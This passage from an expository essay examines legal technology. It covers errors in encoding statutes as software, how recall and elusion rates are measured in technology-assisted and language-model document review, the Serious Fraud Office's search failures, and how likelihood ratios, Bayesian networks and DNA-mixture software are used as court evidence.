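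In a published reply, Giovanni Sartor, a specialist in law and computing, doubts that a technocratic mindset leads to literal reading, because anyone who wants technology to achieve a law's goals has to think about those goals, not just the words. Burdon and colleagues answer that they were describing how people have tended to encode law, not recommending it. Sartor seems right about the labels. The more useful part of the project is listing each ambiguity and requiring someone to resolve it openly. Burdon and colleagues did not measure how often the finished code was wrong, so nobody can compare their results with the students'.

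Lawyers can also disagree among themselves. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) cites a study by Witt and colleagues in which legally trained coders coded Australian copyright law differently unless they first agreed on key terms. Better communication between lawyers and programmers would not have solved that problem.

### Coding law with AI

Language models have changed the task since 2021. A programmer who asks one about undue hardship today will probably find the Brunner test within seconds. That may not help much, given that three teams made up only of programmers ignored the test even though it was on their screens.

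Results with AI-written rules are mixed. In a small test in *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a model drafted a rule from a single sentence of policy in five runs, and every final version passed all six hidden test cases. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), three translations by a model from January 2024 ran and looked plausible but contained errors that nobody noticed until the paper was in preparation. The students in the bankruptcy experiment did not recognise the errors in their own tools either.

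Such code is also easy to test against the wrong thing. Bae studied rules for deciding whether a Korean company counts as a small or medium enterprise, and compared them with 10,901 yearly statements in which listed companies disclosed their status. The rule Bae wrote by hand agreed with 83–86% of the statements, and with 89–90% after Bae added a transitional provision from an appendix to the law.

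Four language models then wrote their own versions. Giving them the right provisions seemed to help less when Bae graded the results against the companies' statements about their status, which can be inaccurate, than when Bae graded them against the handwritten rule. A program can therefore score well because it interprets the law the same way as its grader. This problem is unlikely to affect the finding that 13 bankruptcy tools failed, because courts agree that each debt counts separately. The finding that five were too harsh depends more on how Escher and colleagues read the case law.

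### The objection that code settles meaning too early

Some legal theorists would object to turning a statute into software even if the team made no mistakes. Hildebrandt (2020), in *Code-Driven Law*, starts from the usual division of labour, in which a legislature enacts a text, officials apply it, and courts make the final decision if someone disagrees. Words like "unreasonable" leave room for disagreement, but a programmer has to settle what they mean because a computer cannot act on a condition whose meaning is still open. Enactment, interpretation and application then happen in one step, before any dispute has arisen.

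Hildebrandt calls turning a statute into software "freezing the future". The program can apply only the conditions that somebody thought of beforehand, even if programmers keep adding exceptions. A judge can apply a phrase such as "undue hardship" to a disaster that no legislator imagined.

Diver, in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, argues that any rule can be formalised, so the important questions are who formalises it and what happens to the people affected. The programmer's understanding of a legal concept shapes the code. People misread statutes too, but they can question the text, whereas someone using software may see only the result. Diver's example is Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit. The Child Poverty Action Group, a charity, found that the benefit's software departed from the legislation in places and gave officials too little discretion to correct for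 this, for example by accepting a claim early when fairness required it. Diver also fears a two-tier system in which people who cannot afford a lawyer, such as bankrupt debtors, have to make do with software.

Neither critic rejects all legal software. Diver thinks encoding a draft law can reveal logical mistakes, while the final version stays in ordinary language. Hildebrandt accepts that people can challenge a program's output in court, though she thinks this could cause a surge in litigation. The right to a challenge is little use to people who do not know that the program encodes the law incorrectly. But paper forms and officials' manuals also fix an interpretation before any dispute, so the objection applies to much of ordinary administration. Code is worse mainly when officials cannot depart from it.

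Developers often reply that they would encode only determinate rules and leave standards to people. The legal scholar Harry Surden set out an influential version of this idea in 2010, and the designers of Catala limit their claims similarly. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports the same view among Australian commentators, and *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) argues that only some legal rules should become more formal. *Closing the Loop* (2026) suggests that even where judgment is needed, software could check that a court balancing several rights had discussed all of them, and leave the balancing to the judge.

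The bankruptcy experiment weakens the simple version of this reply. The list of debts is about as determinate as law gets, and 13 of 15 teams got it wrong. The programmers did not notice where the rule ended and the standard began. The law students noticed, but five of the six teams encoded the standard anyway. Even experts may struggle to tell which provisions are clear. Burdon and colleagues mention a two-sentence provision whose grammar allowed 48 readings. Leaving a standard out of the code can also change the law. The programmer who omitted "undue hardship" built a tool in which no student loan could be cancelled, which is harsher than the statute or any court's reading of it.

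But when rules are determinate, a lawyer can write down the right answers before anyone starts programming. Three types of debt give only eight combinations, including no debt of any type. Testing those 13 tools on eight invented debtors, with the correct advice written out for each, would probably have exposed most of the mistakes. Escher and colleagues later found them in much the same way. No lawyer could write such a list for undue hardship. The mixed team that sent student debtors to a lawyer was the most faithful to that part of the law, although its advice would not have helped a debtor who was using the website because they couldn't afford a lawyer.

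## Choosing which documents count as evidence

"Relevant" is a legal standard, like "undue hardship", and applying it takes judgment. When one side in a lawsuit has to hand over the documents relevant to the dispute, a lawyer must judge each one, and nobody can list the right answers for a million emails in advance. Developers say that software finds more of the relevant documents than lawyers do. Testing this claim requires comparing the software's choices with a person's, so the result depends on whose judgment is used.

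Such tests measure recall, the share of the relevant documents that a search finds, and precision, the share of the documents found that are relevant. A lawyer who handed over every document would have perfect recall but very poor precision.

### Lawyers and their own searches

*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) tested a keyword search system that lawyers were using to prepare a case. The searches found less than 20% of the relevant documents in a collection of about 350,000 pages. According to *Full Text Retrieval* (Blair, 1986), the searchers believed they were finding more than 75%.

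Searchers can easily overestimate recall. They can judge precision by reading the results, but recall also depends on relevant documents they never see. A search for "accident" will miss a memo that mentions only "last Tuesday's problem", and nothing on the screen shows that the memo exists. Blair and Maron could estimate recall only by sampling documents that the searches had not retrieved.

Reading every document isn't perfect either. In *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, Grossman and Cormack (2011) analysed a 2009 test organised by TREC, a US government programme for evaluating search technology. They estimated how well the official assessors would have done by reading the whole collection, and found that two teams combining software with human judgment had better recall and precision. This was good evidence that the method could beat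 manual review, but we can't infer much from two successful teams about how an average law firm would do.

The article soon influenced the courts. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), Judge Andrew Peck became the first American judge to approve predictive coding, which lawyers also call technology-assisted review. Grossman and Cormack's *Selected Court Citations* reproduces the passage in which Peck cites their article and says the goal is higher recall and precision than another method would give, at a cost proportionate to the value of the case. The English High Court approved the use of predictive coding in 2016 in *Pyrrho Investments v MWB Property*, where both sides had agreed to use the software.

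### From labelled samples to written instructions

Technology-assisted review usually has four steps:

1. A lawyer who knows the case labels a sample of documents as relevant or irrelevant.
2. A classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, works out which words and phrases distinguish the two groups. It then ranks the remaining documents by how likely they are to be relevant.
3. Reviewers read down the ranking until the side producing the documents decides to stop.
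4. Someone checks a random sample of the discarded pile. The share of relevant documents in that pile is called the elusion rate.

In a version called continuous active learning, the second and third steps repeat. *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2015) explains that the lawyer can begin with a short query or a single relevant document, and the software keeps learning from the reviewers' decisions. If the first thousand documents include 400 relevant ones and the latest thousand include two, stopping may be reasonable, although the lawyer can't tell from the ranking whether the next two relevant documents would have decided the case.

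Language-model review replaces the labels with written instructions. Lawyers already write a protocol for human reviewers, sometimes dozens of pages long, that explains the case and what counts as relevant. *Beyond the Bar*, a 2024 study with co-authors from an e-discovery vendor, used this kind of protocol to prompt GPT-4 in a live case. The model reads each document alongside the instructions and assigns it a category. In aiR, a product from the e-discovery company Relativity, the model also writes an explanation of its answer and an argument against it.

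Written instructions have an advantage over labels because an opponent who obtains them can read the definition of relevance in one place, rather than infer it from thousands of decisions, some of which may contradict each other. However, a classifier's ranking lets lawyers stop at any point, while aiR sorts documents into a few categories. Cormack and Grossman found only two practical cut-offs, one strict and one liberal, and no principled way to choose between them (*Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, 2026).

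### How a low error rate can hide missing evidence

Suppose a company has one million documents, of which 10,000 are relevant, and its software has a recall of 80% and a precision of 50%. The software returns 16,000 documents, of which 8,000 are relevant. It misses the other 2,000 relevant documents, which make up only about 0.2% of the 984,000 it discards. A lawyer could truthfully tell the court that 99.8% of the discarded documents were irrelevant, even though the software had missed a fifth of the relevant ones.

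Checking a random sample of the discarded pile also gives only an imprecise estimate of recall. In a sample of 2,400 documents, the lawyer would expect to find about five relevant ones. A count of five is consistent with roughly 700 to 4,800 relevant documents in the whole pile, so the true recall could be anywhere from 63% to 92%.

Lawyers rely on elusion rates. In *James v. Cerebras Systems*, a California case from July 2026, the parties agreed to sample the documents that AI had rejected, with 95% confidence and a margin of error of two percentage points. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) reports that the parties expected the elusion rate to be no more than 3%. Software that returned nothing would meet that limit in the example above, because only 1% of the million documents are relevant.

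A lawyer can estimate recall by labelling a random sample of the whole collection and calculating what share of the relevant documents in the sample the software found. But when relevant documents are rare, the sample has to be large. A sample of 1,000 from the million documents would contain only about ten relevant ones, too few for a useful estimate.

### Measuring language-model review

In June 2026 the American law firm Redgrave published a comparison of two reviews, based on 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. A document was relevant only if it showed that someone had complied with, broken or recklessly disregarded US rules on marketing medicines and controlled substances. In one review, a team of 24 people spent 1,123 hours reading documents chosen by Relativity's older ranking software. In the other, one lawyer spent 18 hours instructing and running aiR.

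An expert then labelled a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing either set of results, and found 73 relevant ones. The language model had found 64 of these, a recall of 88%, while the team had found 47, or 64%. The model's precision was lower, at 29% compared with the team's 39%.

The study is not clearly independent of the industry. Redgrave specialises in this kind of work, and its co-managing partner, Keeling, called the study independent in *Results Are In*, a summary of the findings on Relativity's website. Cimplifi, an e-discovery company that supported the study, describes itself as a "neutral participant" in *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026). But Redgrave also gave its data to outside researchers, who reached a less flattering conclusion.

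Those researchers were Cormack and Grossman. They noticed that the two reviews had done different jobs. Human reviewers had the final say on every document that the older software chose, while nobody filtered the language model's choices. When Cormack and Grossman applied the same procedure to both tools, the language model's advantage disappeared:

| Who has the final say | Recall with the older software | Recall with the language model |
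|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 64% | 59.5% |
| The software | 97.2% | 88% |

The original headline compared the table's top left figure with its bottom right one. The older software reached 97.2% by selecting about three-quarters of the collection, so that figure is not a practical result. The table is more useful for showing where evidence was lost. The older software passed about 71 of the 73 relevant documents to the reviewers, who rejected 24 of them.

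The reviewers and the expert agreed on only 32% of the documents that either marked relevant, but the reviewers may not all have been careless. In earlier studies, professional reviewers agreed with each other on 16% to 35% by the same measure. When one expert labelled documents twice, the two sets of labels overlapped by 60% to 81%. A tool's recall therefore partly measures how closely its instructions or labels match the views of whoever labels the test documents.

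Cormack and Grossman also tested a classifier trained on only 2,000 of the reviewers' labels. It roughly matched the language model and agreed with the expert more closely than the reviewers had. Like the model that outperformed the bail judges it imitated, it may have averaged out some of the reviewers' individual mistakes. Cormack and Grossman developed this method, so they have an interest in the result, though anyone can inspect the code on which the software is based. Redgrave's prompts are confidential, and Relativity would not give Cormack and Grossman enough pricing information to compare costs.

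The human team's quality check had reported a recall of 100%. Cameron explains in *Gen AI TAR* that the standard check could not detect a relevant document that a reviewer had read and wrongly rejected. The software also used the mistake to guide its later choices. The lawyers followed an accepted method and would have certified a review that missed more than a third of the evidence. The expert's sample put the elusion rate, the share of relevant documents among those the team had left behind, at 3%, around the limit in the *Cerebras* agreement.

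Redgrave also showed the expert the language model's reasons for 151 documents that he had marked irrelevant and the model had not. The expert changed ten to relevant and six to borderline, and kept his original answer for the other 135. Keeling presents the changes as the model helping an expert find his own mistakes, while Cameron calls them automation bias. Neither can be sure unless a second expert checks the changes, but the first expert did not defer to the model on everything.

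Other recent studies had closer industry involvement. For *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, Keeling, Mangum and colleagues worked with a client and an e-discovery vendor to test aiR, a generative AI tool, on 1,600 documents from an earlier case. Measured against the human reviewers' decisions, aiR had a recall of 89% and a precision of 85%. It was less consistent at sorting documents by legal issue. In March 2025 the legal AI company Syllo announced a white paper with a Carnegie Mellon professor and 25 practitioners, which reported that Syllo's system far exceeded performance benchmarks.

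Precision depends heavily on the documents, since the same product achieved 85% on one set and 29% on another. Keeling says precision tends to be low when relevant documents are rare, as they were in the opioid archive. This is at most part of the explanation, because relevant emails were much rarer in the 2009 TREC test, yet the results that Cormack and Grossman cite had precision between 67% and 88%.

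The time savings are so large that a better experiment would probably still find them. The evidence on quality supports a weaker claim, that a language model can match an ordinary review team. It does not show that language models are better than older classifiers, which already did this job cheaply. Even so, document selection is unusually well tested for legal AI. *From Process to Evidence* calls it the narrow exception in a field that otherwise lacks a body of evidence, partly because researchers can count right and wrong labels, which they cannot do for a summary of the same documents.

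### Who sets the terms in a civil case

The side that holds the documents usually decides how to search for what the other side has requested. Its lawyers interpret the request, label the samples or write the prompt, and choose when to stop. They have to act reasonably, and the cost must be proportionate to the case. But they also work for a client who may benefit if the search leaves out certain documents.

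*Schulte v. LinkedIn*, decided in California in July 2026, shows how hard it can be for an opponent to examine this process. LinkedIn planned to filter its documents with 25 keyword searches and let aiR make the final decisions on relevance, while people checked samples. *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (Peck, 2026) calls it the first federal decision to accept such a use of generative AI. The court did not have to rule on aiR's role, because the plaintiffs never challenged it.

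The plaintiffs objected to the keyword filter. When a company uses two filters, each can miss relevant documents. If keywords catch 70% of the relevant documents and the AI finds 88% of those, the overall recall is about 62%, even though the AI's own recall is 88%. The court allowed the keyword filter because the plaintiffs had not shown that any of the 25 searches was too narrow. Without the filter, LinkedIn would have had to process several terabytes of data from 19 people. The court told the two sides to discuss the searches and let them return to court if they could not agree.

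The court also refused to make LinkedIn reveal its elusion estimates, its error rate or the number of people checking the AI. American courts disfavour "discovery on discovery", or demands for information about how the other side searched. *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) explains that a party must first identify a specific deficiency. The plaintiffs had pointed only to the number of documents the AI would review, 204,444.

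This rule protects companies from speculative requests, but it makes it hard for opponents to obtain the error rate, which is one of the best ways to discover a deficiency. They can still look for other signs, such as an email that a third party produced but the company did not, or bargain for access before the search begins. In *Cerebras*, the parties agreed to disclose all their prompts and to show any later changes within three business days. Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) advises lawyers who want such information to include it in the agreement at the start. This works best for a party with something to offer in return.

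Some judges order more disclosure. In *FTC v. Uber*, decided in the same district on 2 July 2026, the court made Uber hand over a random sample of the training documents that its reviewers had marked irrelevant. The sample would show how the reviewers had trained the software to identify relevant documents. Berman, Ghavi and colleagues (2026) note in *When the AI Is the Reviewer* that American courts have long been split on how much a party must reveal. They advise lawyers to treat prompts as confidential legal work, though it is unclear whether courts will agree. In most cases, it seems fairer to request a sample of rejected documents than the prompts, because the sample reveals mistakes without exposing a lawyer's strategy.

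### When the prosecution runs the search

A civil court can tolerate some missing documents if finding them would cost more than they are worth. In a criminal case, one missed message may clear the accused, and the people running the search are often trying to prove guilt. Recall gives every relevant document equal weight, so a search that found 99% of the relevant messages could still have missed the alibi. If investigators trained a classifier mainly on incriminating messages, it may be especially likely to miss an alibi such as a text about collecting a child from school, which looks nothing like a text about a drug deal.

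Prosecutors in England and Wales must disclose material that might reasonably be considered capable of undermining their case or helping the defence. Police and other investigators first decide what is relevant. Relevant material includes anything that appears to have some bearing on the investigation, unless it could not affect the case. The defence can explain which issues are in dispute, but it doesn't control the search.

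A single software setting can defeat these rules, as happened at the Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which prosecutes complex fraud and bribery. In 2009 the SFO set up its document software, Autonomy, to treat certain punctuation marks as part of the word before them. A search for "bribe" would miss the sentence "I have paid a bribe." because the full stop made it a different word. Christopher Houssemayne du Boulay, a defence solicitor, recalls that the SFO wrote in 2022 to say it had missed a document supporting his client, a former executive of the security company G4S, "because of the punctuation". The SFO had not mentioned the setting when it invited the defence to suggest search terms. The SFO dropped the case about six months after the letter.

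A second fault affected the prosecution of a consultant and two former executives of London Mining, an iron ore company, on charges of conspiring to bribe an official in Sierra Leone. Autonomy had failed to open some files that contained other files, such as zipped folders, and nobody reprocessed them for years. The unopened files held about 600,000 others, many of them new to the case. The SFO could not be ready for trial and offered no evidence in February 2026. As a result, a serious bribery case never reached trial, and the defendants had spent about three years facing charges.

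In a statement that month, the Serious Fraud Office (2026) said it had checked all but three of 66 past convictions for the search problem and found nothing that cast doubt on them. It was also reviewing about 20 cases that the second fault might have affected. Houssemayne du Boulay says it is unclear how many of the 66 reviews involved rerunning the searches. Without rerunning them, reviewers could not be sure which documents the original searches had missed. None of this involved a language model, and a newer product would not have shown the defence how the SFO had configured the old one.

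The British government now wants investigators to use more software. The Home Office's *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime* (2026), its response to two independent reviews, promises to change the official code to make clear that people need not read every item. The change would cover both the search for relevant material and the prosecutor's later decision about what to disclose. Some change is hard to avoid because around 20,000 devices may be waiting for police analysis at any time. The government also promises to develop a protocol on AI with prosecutors, judges and defence representatives.

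The plans are weaker on letting the defence test the software. One review proposed that an officer certify that any advanced technology was correctly configured and competently used. The government preferred to rely on assurance across the whole organisation. That might work better than certification by an officer who does not understand the program, but the SFO was responsible for its own system, and its problems still lasted for years.

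The same review proposed an "Intensive Disclosure Regime" for the most complex cases. Prosecutors would tell the court how they had configured their tools, the defence would respond, and a judge could decide whether to give the defence access to the software. The government has committed only to exploring a pilot. Under the planned code, the defence could still object to a search, but should do so early and link the objection to its case. A defendant who did not know about the punctuation fault could hardly have objected to it in this way.

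### Checking case files in Shanghai

Chinese courts also use software to check case files for missing evidence. Shanghai launched its "206" system in 2017, partly to prevent wrongful convictions. It compares a case file with a list of the evidence an offence normally requires, and looks for contradictions. For example, a homicide file without a post-mortem report should produce a warning. China Daily reported that by 2019 the system included guides to collecting evidence for 102 common types of case.

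Such a system depends on who decides what a complete file contains. A product manager at the technology company involved said the key was to set a standard from which the system could learn which evidence was essential and what made a chain of proof complete. A Shanghai judge added that the standard would vary with the type of case. A checklist can help police remember routine steps, but it will not help them find an unusual witness whom nobody thought to list. A warning about missing evidence may also help the prosecution repair a weak case, which is desirable only if the new evidence is sound.

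The published results make it hard to judge how well the system works. China Daily's *AI takes a look at legal evidence* (2017) reported the Shanghai High People's Court's claim that the system had reviewed 60 cases in a month and correctly identified 48 flaws. We would also need the number of flaws it missed to calculate recall, and the number of false warnings to calculate precision.

*When Algorithms Meet Justice* (Wu and Lin, 2026) describes a system that has grown well beyond checking evidence and now also recommends sentences. Using data from Shanghai's prosecution service, Wu and Lin found that cases handled with AI took 23% less time. This may help defendants in custody, but it does not show that the files were more complete. Wu and Lin also found that defence lawyers had no access to the system and often did not know that prosecutors were using it, and they suggest giving the defence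 access to such tools. A defence lawyer could then run the same check on the prosecution's file and ask the court about any warning that the police had ignored.

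## Weighing evidence by computer for judges and jurors

Judges and jurors usually decide how much the evidence proves without using numbers. Software can put a figure on the strength of one piece of evidence, or combine many pieces into a single probability. This might correct mistakes that people often make with rare matches and repeated testimony. But every figure depends on someone's assumptions, and jurors who cannot see those assumptions may simply trust the number.

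### The likelihood ratio

Suppose a burglar cuts himself on a window, and one person in 1,000, including the defendant, has blood with the same features. The probability that the defendant's blood would match is 1 if he left the blood and one in 1,000 if someone else did. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second, which here is 1,000.

The ratio describes the evidence, not the defendant. To get the probability that he left the blood, we also need the odds before anyone tested it. Bayes' theorem, a basic rule of probability, connects the two:

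odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

If 10,000 other people could equally well have left the blood, the odds that the defendant left it start at 1 to 10,000. Multiplying by 1,000 gives 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. Counting people gives the same answer, because about ten of the 10,000 others will match by chance, making the defendant one of roughly eleven people who fit.

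Many people who hear "one in 1,000" conclude that the defendant is 99.9% certain to be the source. William Thompson and Edward Schumann named this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy in 1987. They also described a defence attorney's fallacy, in which the lawyer dismisses the match because ten other people would fit too. The match is still useful evidence, because it raised the probability that the defendant is the source about 900-fold, from 0.01% to 9%.

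Journalists can make the same mistake. In 2020, police in San Diego found a handgun in a car Francisco Ortiz was travelling in, and a laboratory used software called STRmix to analyse DNA from the gun. The likelihood ratio was 540 million, which means that the DNA results were 540 million times more probable if Ortiz had contributed DNA than if he had not. Criminal Legal News' *Probabilistic Genotyping Trial* wrongly describes the ratio as meaning that Ortiz was "540 million times more likely than not" to have contributed DNA.

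If a ratio that large was right, it would be overwhelmingly likely that Ortiz had contributed DNA, under almost any starting assumption. Even then, the ratio would not show that he had held the gun, because, as Stiffelman points out in the Berkeley Journal of Criminal Law, cells can travel to an object from someone who never touched it.

Software that reports only a likelihood ratio leaves the starting odds to the jury, and jurors have little legal guidance on choosing them. If the presumption of innocence meant starting at zero, no evidence could lead to a conviction, because zero times any number is zero. Starting at 50% would mean treating every defendant as equally likely to be guilty or innocent before the trial began. Sallavaci, in *Algorithms on Trial*, asks whether reporting evidence as a likelihood ratio infringes the presumption. The ratio alone probably does not, since it is not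 a probability of guilt. The risk is greater if a program combines the ratio with starting odds that its developer chose.

### Combining evidence in a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network is a diagram for combining evidence. Each box represents a fact or a piece of evidence, and an arrow shows that one box affects the probability of another. Every box has a table of probabilities. When someone enters what a witness said or a laboratory found, the computer uses Bayes' theorem to update the probabilities of the other boxes.

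The arrows matter because two pieces of evidence may not be worth twice as much as one. Suppose the odds that a defendant is guilty start at 1 to 1,000, and two neighbours each say they saw him leave the burgled house. Each statement alone has a likelihood ratio of 100.

| How the second neighbour knows | Combined ratio | Probability that he was there |
|---|---|---|
| She saw him herself | 10,000 | 91% |
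| She saw someone, then discussed it with the first neighbour | 1,000 | 50% |
| She is repeating what the first neighbour told her | 100 | 9% |

In the middle row, the modeller assumes that her statement still makes his presence ten times more likely. In the diagram, an arrow from the first statement to the second represents one neighbour's influence on the other, and the table behind the arrow sets the strength of that influence. The testimony is the same in every row, so the modeller's choice of strength can decide the result.

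Developers argue that this is a reason to use networks. Jurors also have to decide whether one witness is repeating another, and they may count the same sighting twice without noticing. In a network, an opponent can point out the missing arrow, add it and see what happens to the answer, which nobody can do with a jury's private discussion.

But the network needs numbers that nobody has measured. If a witness's reliability depends on five yes-or-no facts, such as whether it was dark and whether she knew the defendant, the full table needs a probability for each of 32 combinations. A modeller can simplify the table, but will still have to guess many of the values. Those guesses are easier to challenge when they are written down, provided the defence can afford someone who understands the model.

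### Networks built from stories

The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie found that jurors naturally arrange evidence into a story of what happened, rather than a table. In a 1988 experiment, they gave mock jurors the same evidence about a killing in different orders. When the prosecution's evidence followed the order of events and the defence's came witness by witness, 78% voted to convict. When the two sides swapped formats, 31% did.

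The difference is large for a change that added no facts, and it supports the developers' view that unaided judgment needs help. It also suggests that software should let people compare whole accounts of a crime. Charlotte Vlek, Henry Prakken, Silja Renooij and Bart Verheij developed a method for doing this with Bayesian networks and tried it on a Dutch murder case.

One method represents each competing story as a box in a network, with arrows to the events that make it up. If the prosecution says that a man quarrelled with his partner, bought a knife and killed her, evidence that he bought the knife makes the whole story more probable, including the quarrel. Another part of the network ensures that exactly one story can be true. A judge can read each story in ordinary language and see which of its events lack evidence.

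This makes it important to include every plausible story, since a network cannot account for a suspect whom nobody put in it. If the prosecution's and the defence's accounts start out equally likely, and the evidence is ten times more probable under the prosecution's, the probability of the prosecution's account rises to 91%. If there is a third story, in which the victim's brother did it, and it starts out as likely as the other two and explains the evidence as well as the prosecution's, that probability is only 48%.

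As with the sublease example in legal debugging, a case that a court has already decided cannot show whether the method would help judges reach better decisions.

### Adams, T and the English courts

English courts have been reluctant to let jurors do these calculations. In *R v Adams*, DNA was the prosecution's only evidence that Denis Adams had committed a rape. The victim did not pick him out at an identity parade and said he did not look like her attacker. His girlfriend gave him an alibi. The prosecution put the chance of a random match at one in 200 million, a figure the defence disputed.

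The defence called Peter Donnelly, a statistician, to show the jury how to combine the DNA with the evidence in Adams's favour. Suppose, for example, that 200,000 local men could have committed the crime, that the victim's failure to identify Adams was nine times as probable if he was innocent, and that the alibi was twice as probable if he was innocent. Before the DNA, the odds against him being the attacker are then 3.6 million to 1. The prosecution's DNA figure raises the probability that he was the attacker to 98%, but a figure of one in two million raises it to only 36%.

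The jury convicted Adams. In 1996 the Court of Appeal ordered a retrial because the judge had not properly explained what jurors should do if they did not want to use Bayes' theorem. A second jury, which also heard about the theorem, convicted him again, and this time his appeal failed. The court disapproved of giving jurors such methods because it thought they should weigh evidence together using common sense and their knowledge of the world.

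The court's objection was practical, since twelve jurors are unlikely to agree on the probability that a girlfriend is telling the truth. But its solution left the prosecution with a very impressive number and the defence with none. The defence had used Bayes' theorem to try to show that the other evidence could matter even against a figure like 200 million.

In *R v T* (2010), a footwear examiner had compared a mark at a murder scene with the defendant's trainers. In the notes, the examiner multiplied 5 for the pattern on the sole, 10 for the size and 2 for the wear to get a likelihood ratio of 100. The examiner's report to the court mentioned only "moderate" scientific support and did not show the calculation. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction and held that examiners should not use such formulas for footwear because the statistics about shoes were not reliable enough, though it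 accepted that DNA was different.

Many statisticians thought banning the formula was a mistake. An examiner who calls a match significant must have some idea of how common the shoes are, and the ban only hides it. The ruling is strongest on disclosure, because the defence needed to see the notes to question the numbers and how they were combined. If the sole pattern belonged to one shoe in 50 instead of one in five, the ratio would be 1,000. Multiplying the numbers also assumed that pattern and size were unrelated, which would be wrong if the model sold mainly in certain sizes.

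### How DNA-mixture software works

The distinction between footwear and DNA was easier to defend when most DNA samples came from one person. Laboratories examine about 20 places in the genome where a short sequence repeats, and the number of repeats varies between people. A person has two repeat counts at each place, one from each parent. The equipment displays them as peaks, whose heights depend roughly on how much DNA is present.

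A swab from a gun may contain DNA from several people. The peaks in the test results overlap, some are too faint to appear, and others are noise. Analysts traditionally used only the peaks above a minimum height. Perlin, Dormer and colleagues (2014), in *TrueAllele Casework on Virginia DNA Mixture Evidence*, argue that this discards a lot of identifying information. They compared manual methods with TrueAllele, a program sold by Mark Perlin's company Cybergenetics, on 92 mixtures from 72 criminal cases.

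Manual interpretation could also be biased. *First impressions matter* (2025) describes the criticism that analysts sometimes settled on one reading of a mixture before estimating how rare it was. Probabilistic genotyping software can consider many combinations of contributors and give more weight to those that fit the peaks better.

In a simplified example, the program assigns an 80% probability to one contributor having the values 14 and 16 at one place. The defendant has the same pair, as do 5% of the population. The ratio for that place is 80% divided by 5%, or 16. If the analyst uses a comparison population in which the pair is twice as common, the ratio falls to 8. If the program treats a faint peak at 16 as noise and lowers the probability from 80% to 1%, the ratio becomes 0.2, which favours the defendant.

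The program multiplies the ratios from all the places it examines. If one program's ratio is twice another's at each of 21 places, its final result will be about two million times larger. Small technical differences between programs can therefore lead to very different figures in court.

### What the analyst decides

The analyst makes choices too. SWGDAM, the American working group that issues guidance for DNA laboratories, says the software is not intended to replace human interpretation. Someone usually has to estimate how many people contributed, and the analyst in the Ortiz case chose five. Newer versions of STRmix can allow for uncertainty between two consecutive numbers, such as four and five, according to *DNA Mixture Deconvolution*, a 2026 review.

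The analyst also enters the two accounts that the program will compare. *Mixed DNA profile controversy revisited* re-examined an earlier mock case in which a program called LRmix Studio had apparently linked eight people to a mixture from only two. It found that someone had entered the accounts incorrectly, which forced the program to attribute most of the DNA to stray contamination. As a result, the likelihood ratios were 60 to 70 orders of magnitude (at least 60 extra zeros) too large.

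The peak heights, which that program ignores, could rule out five of the eight people. A trained analyst might have caught the mistake, but a juror who heard only the final figure would probably have thought the evidence was extremely strong.

When analysts use the programs properly, they usually get similar answers. The 2026 review reports consistent STRmix results across 31 laboratories and 2,825 mixtures. It also reports that the ratios from STRmix and EuroForMix, an open-source program, generally differed by less than a factor of ten. When forensic scientists ran 48 mock samples from two to four people through STRmix and TrueAllele, the programs reached the same broad conclusion in about 91% of 152 comparisons, but differed enough to change it in the other 9%.

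These results are reassuring for samples with plenty of DNA. They are weaker evidence of how the software performs on the faint, complicated mixtures for which courts most need it, because a program can do well on average and still be unreliable on the hardest tenth of cases.

### Two programs and one drug package

A federal drug case in California shows how much the programs' findings can differ. The defence asked for DNA tests on two packages, and experts analysed the results with both STRmix and TrueAllele. William Thompson, who helped name the prosecutor's fallacy, examined the analyses of one package in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* (2023).

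Both programs' results favoured the defendant, but their estimates of the strength of the evidence differed by a factor of at least 50,000. STRmix calculated that the evidence was 24 times more probable if he had not contributed DNA than if he had. TrueAllele's figure was between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the population used for comparison.

A juror could reasonably treat those numbers very differently. Suppose other evidence made it ten times more likely than not that the man's DNA was on the package. A ratio of 24 in his favour would lower the probability to 29%, which still leaves real doubt, while a ratio of 1.2 million would lower it to about one in 120,000.

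Thompson compared the results at each place in the genome and traced the gap between 24 and 1.2 million to small differences in how the programs modelled the data, which peaks they used and how much DNA they attributed to each person. Differences averaging a factor of about 1.7 at each of 21 places would produce the whole gap. He also criticised an ad hoc procedure that TrueAllele used at some places.

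The makers of TrueAllele think the explanation is simpler. Perlin, Butt and Wilson (2023), in a *Commentary on* Thompson's article, note that TrueAllele used 210 peaks and STRmix only 24, because the laboratory's threshold excluded the rest. They ran STRmix again with different thresholds:

| Minimum peak height | Peaks used | STRmix ratio in the defendant's favour |
|---|---|---|
| 90 units | 11 | 3.35 |
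| 40 units (used in the case) | 24 | 24 |
| 20 units | 38 | 30.5 million |
| 10 units | 54 | 4.8 million |

Perlin and colleagues conclude that more data gives more information, and that STRmix would have largely agreed with TrueAllele if it had been given more of the peaks. The table partly supports them, since changing one setting closed most of the gap. But in the last row, which does not fit the pattern, adding 16 peaks made the ratio about six times smaller, so some of those peaks either supported the opposite conclusion or were noise.

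A laboratory should lower the threshold only if it has evidence that the fainter peaks are reliable, not to get a more impressive answer. TrueAllele tries to model the noise instead of using a threshold, so its results depend on how good that model is. The table cannot show this, because nobody knew for certain whose DNA was on the package.

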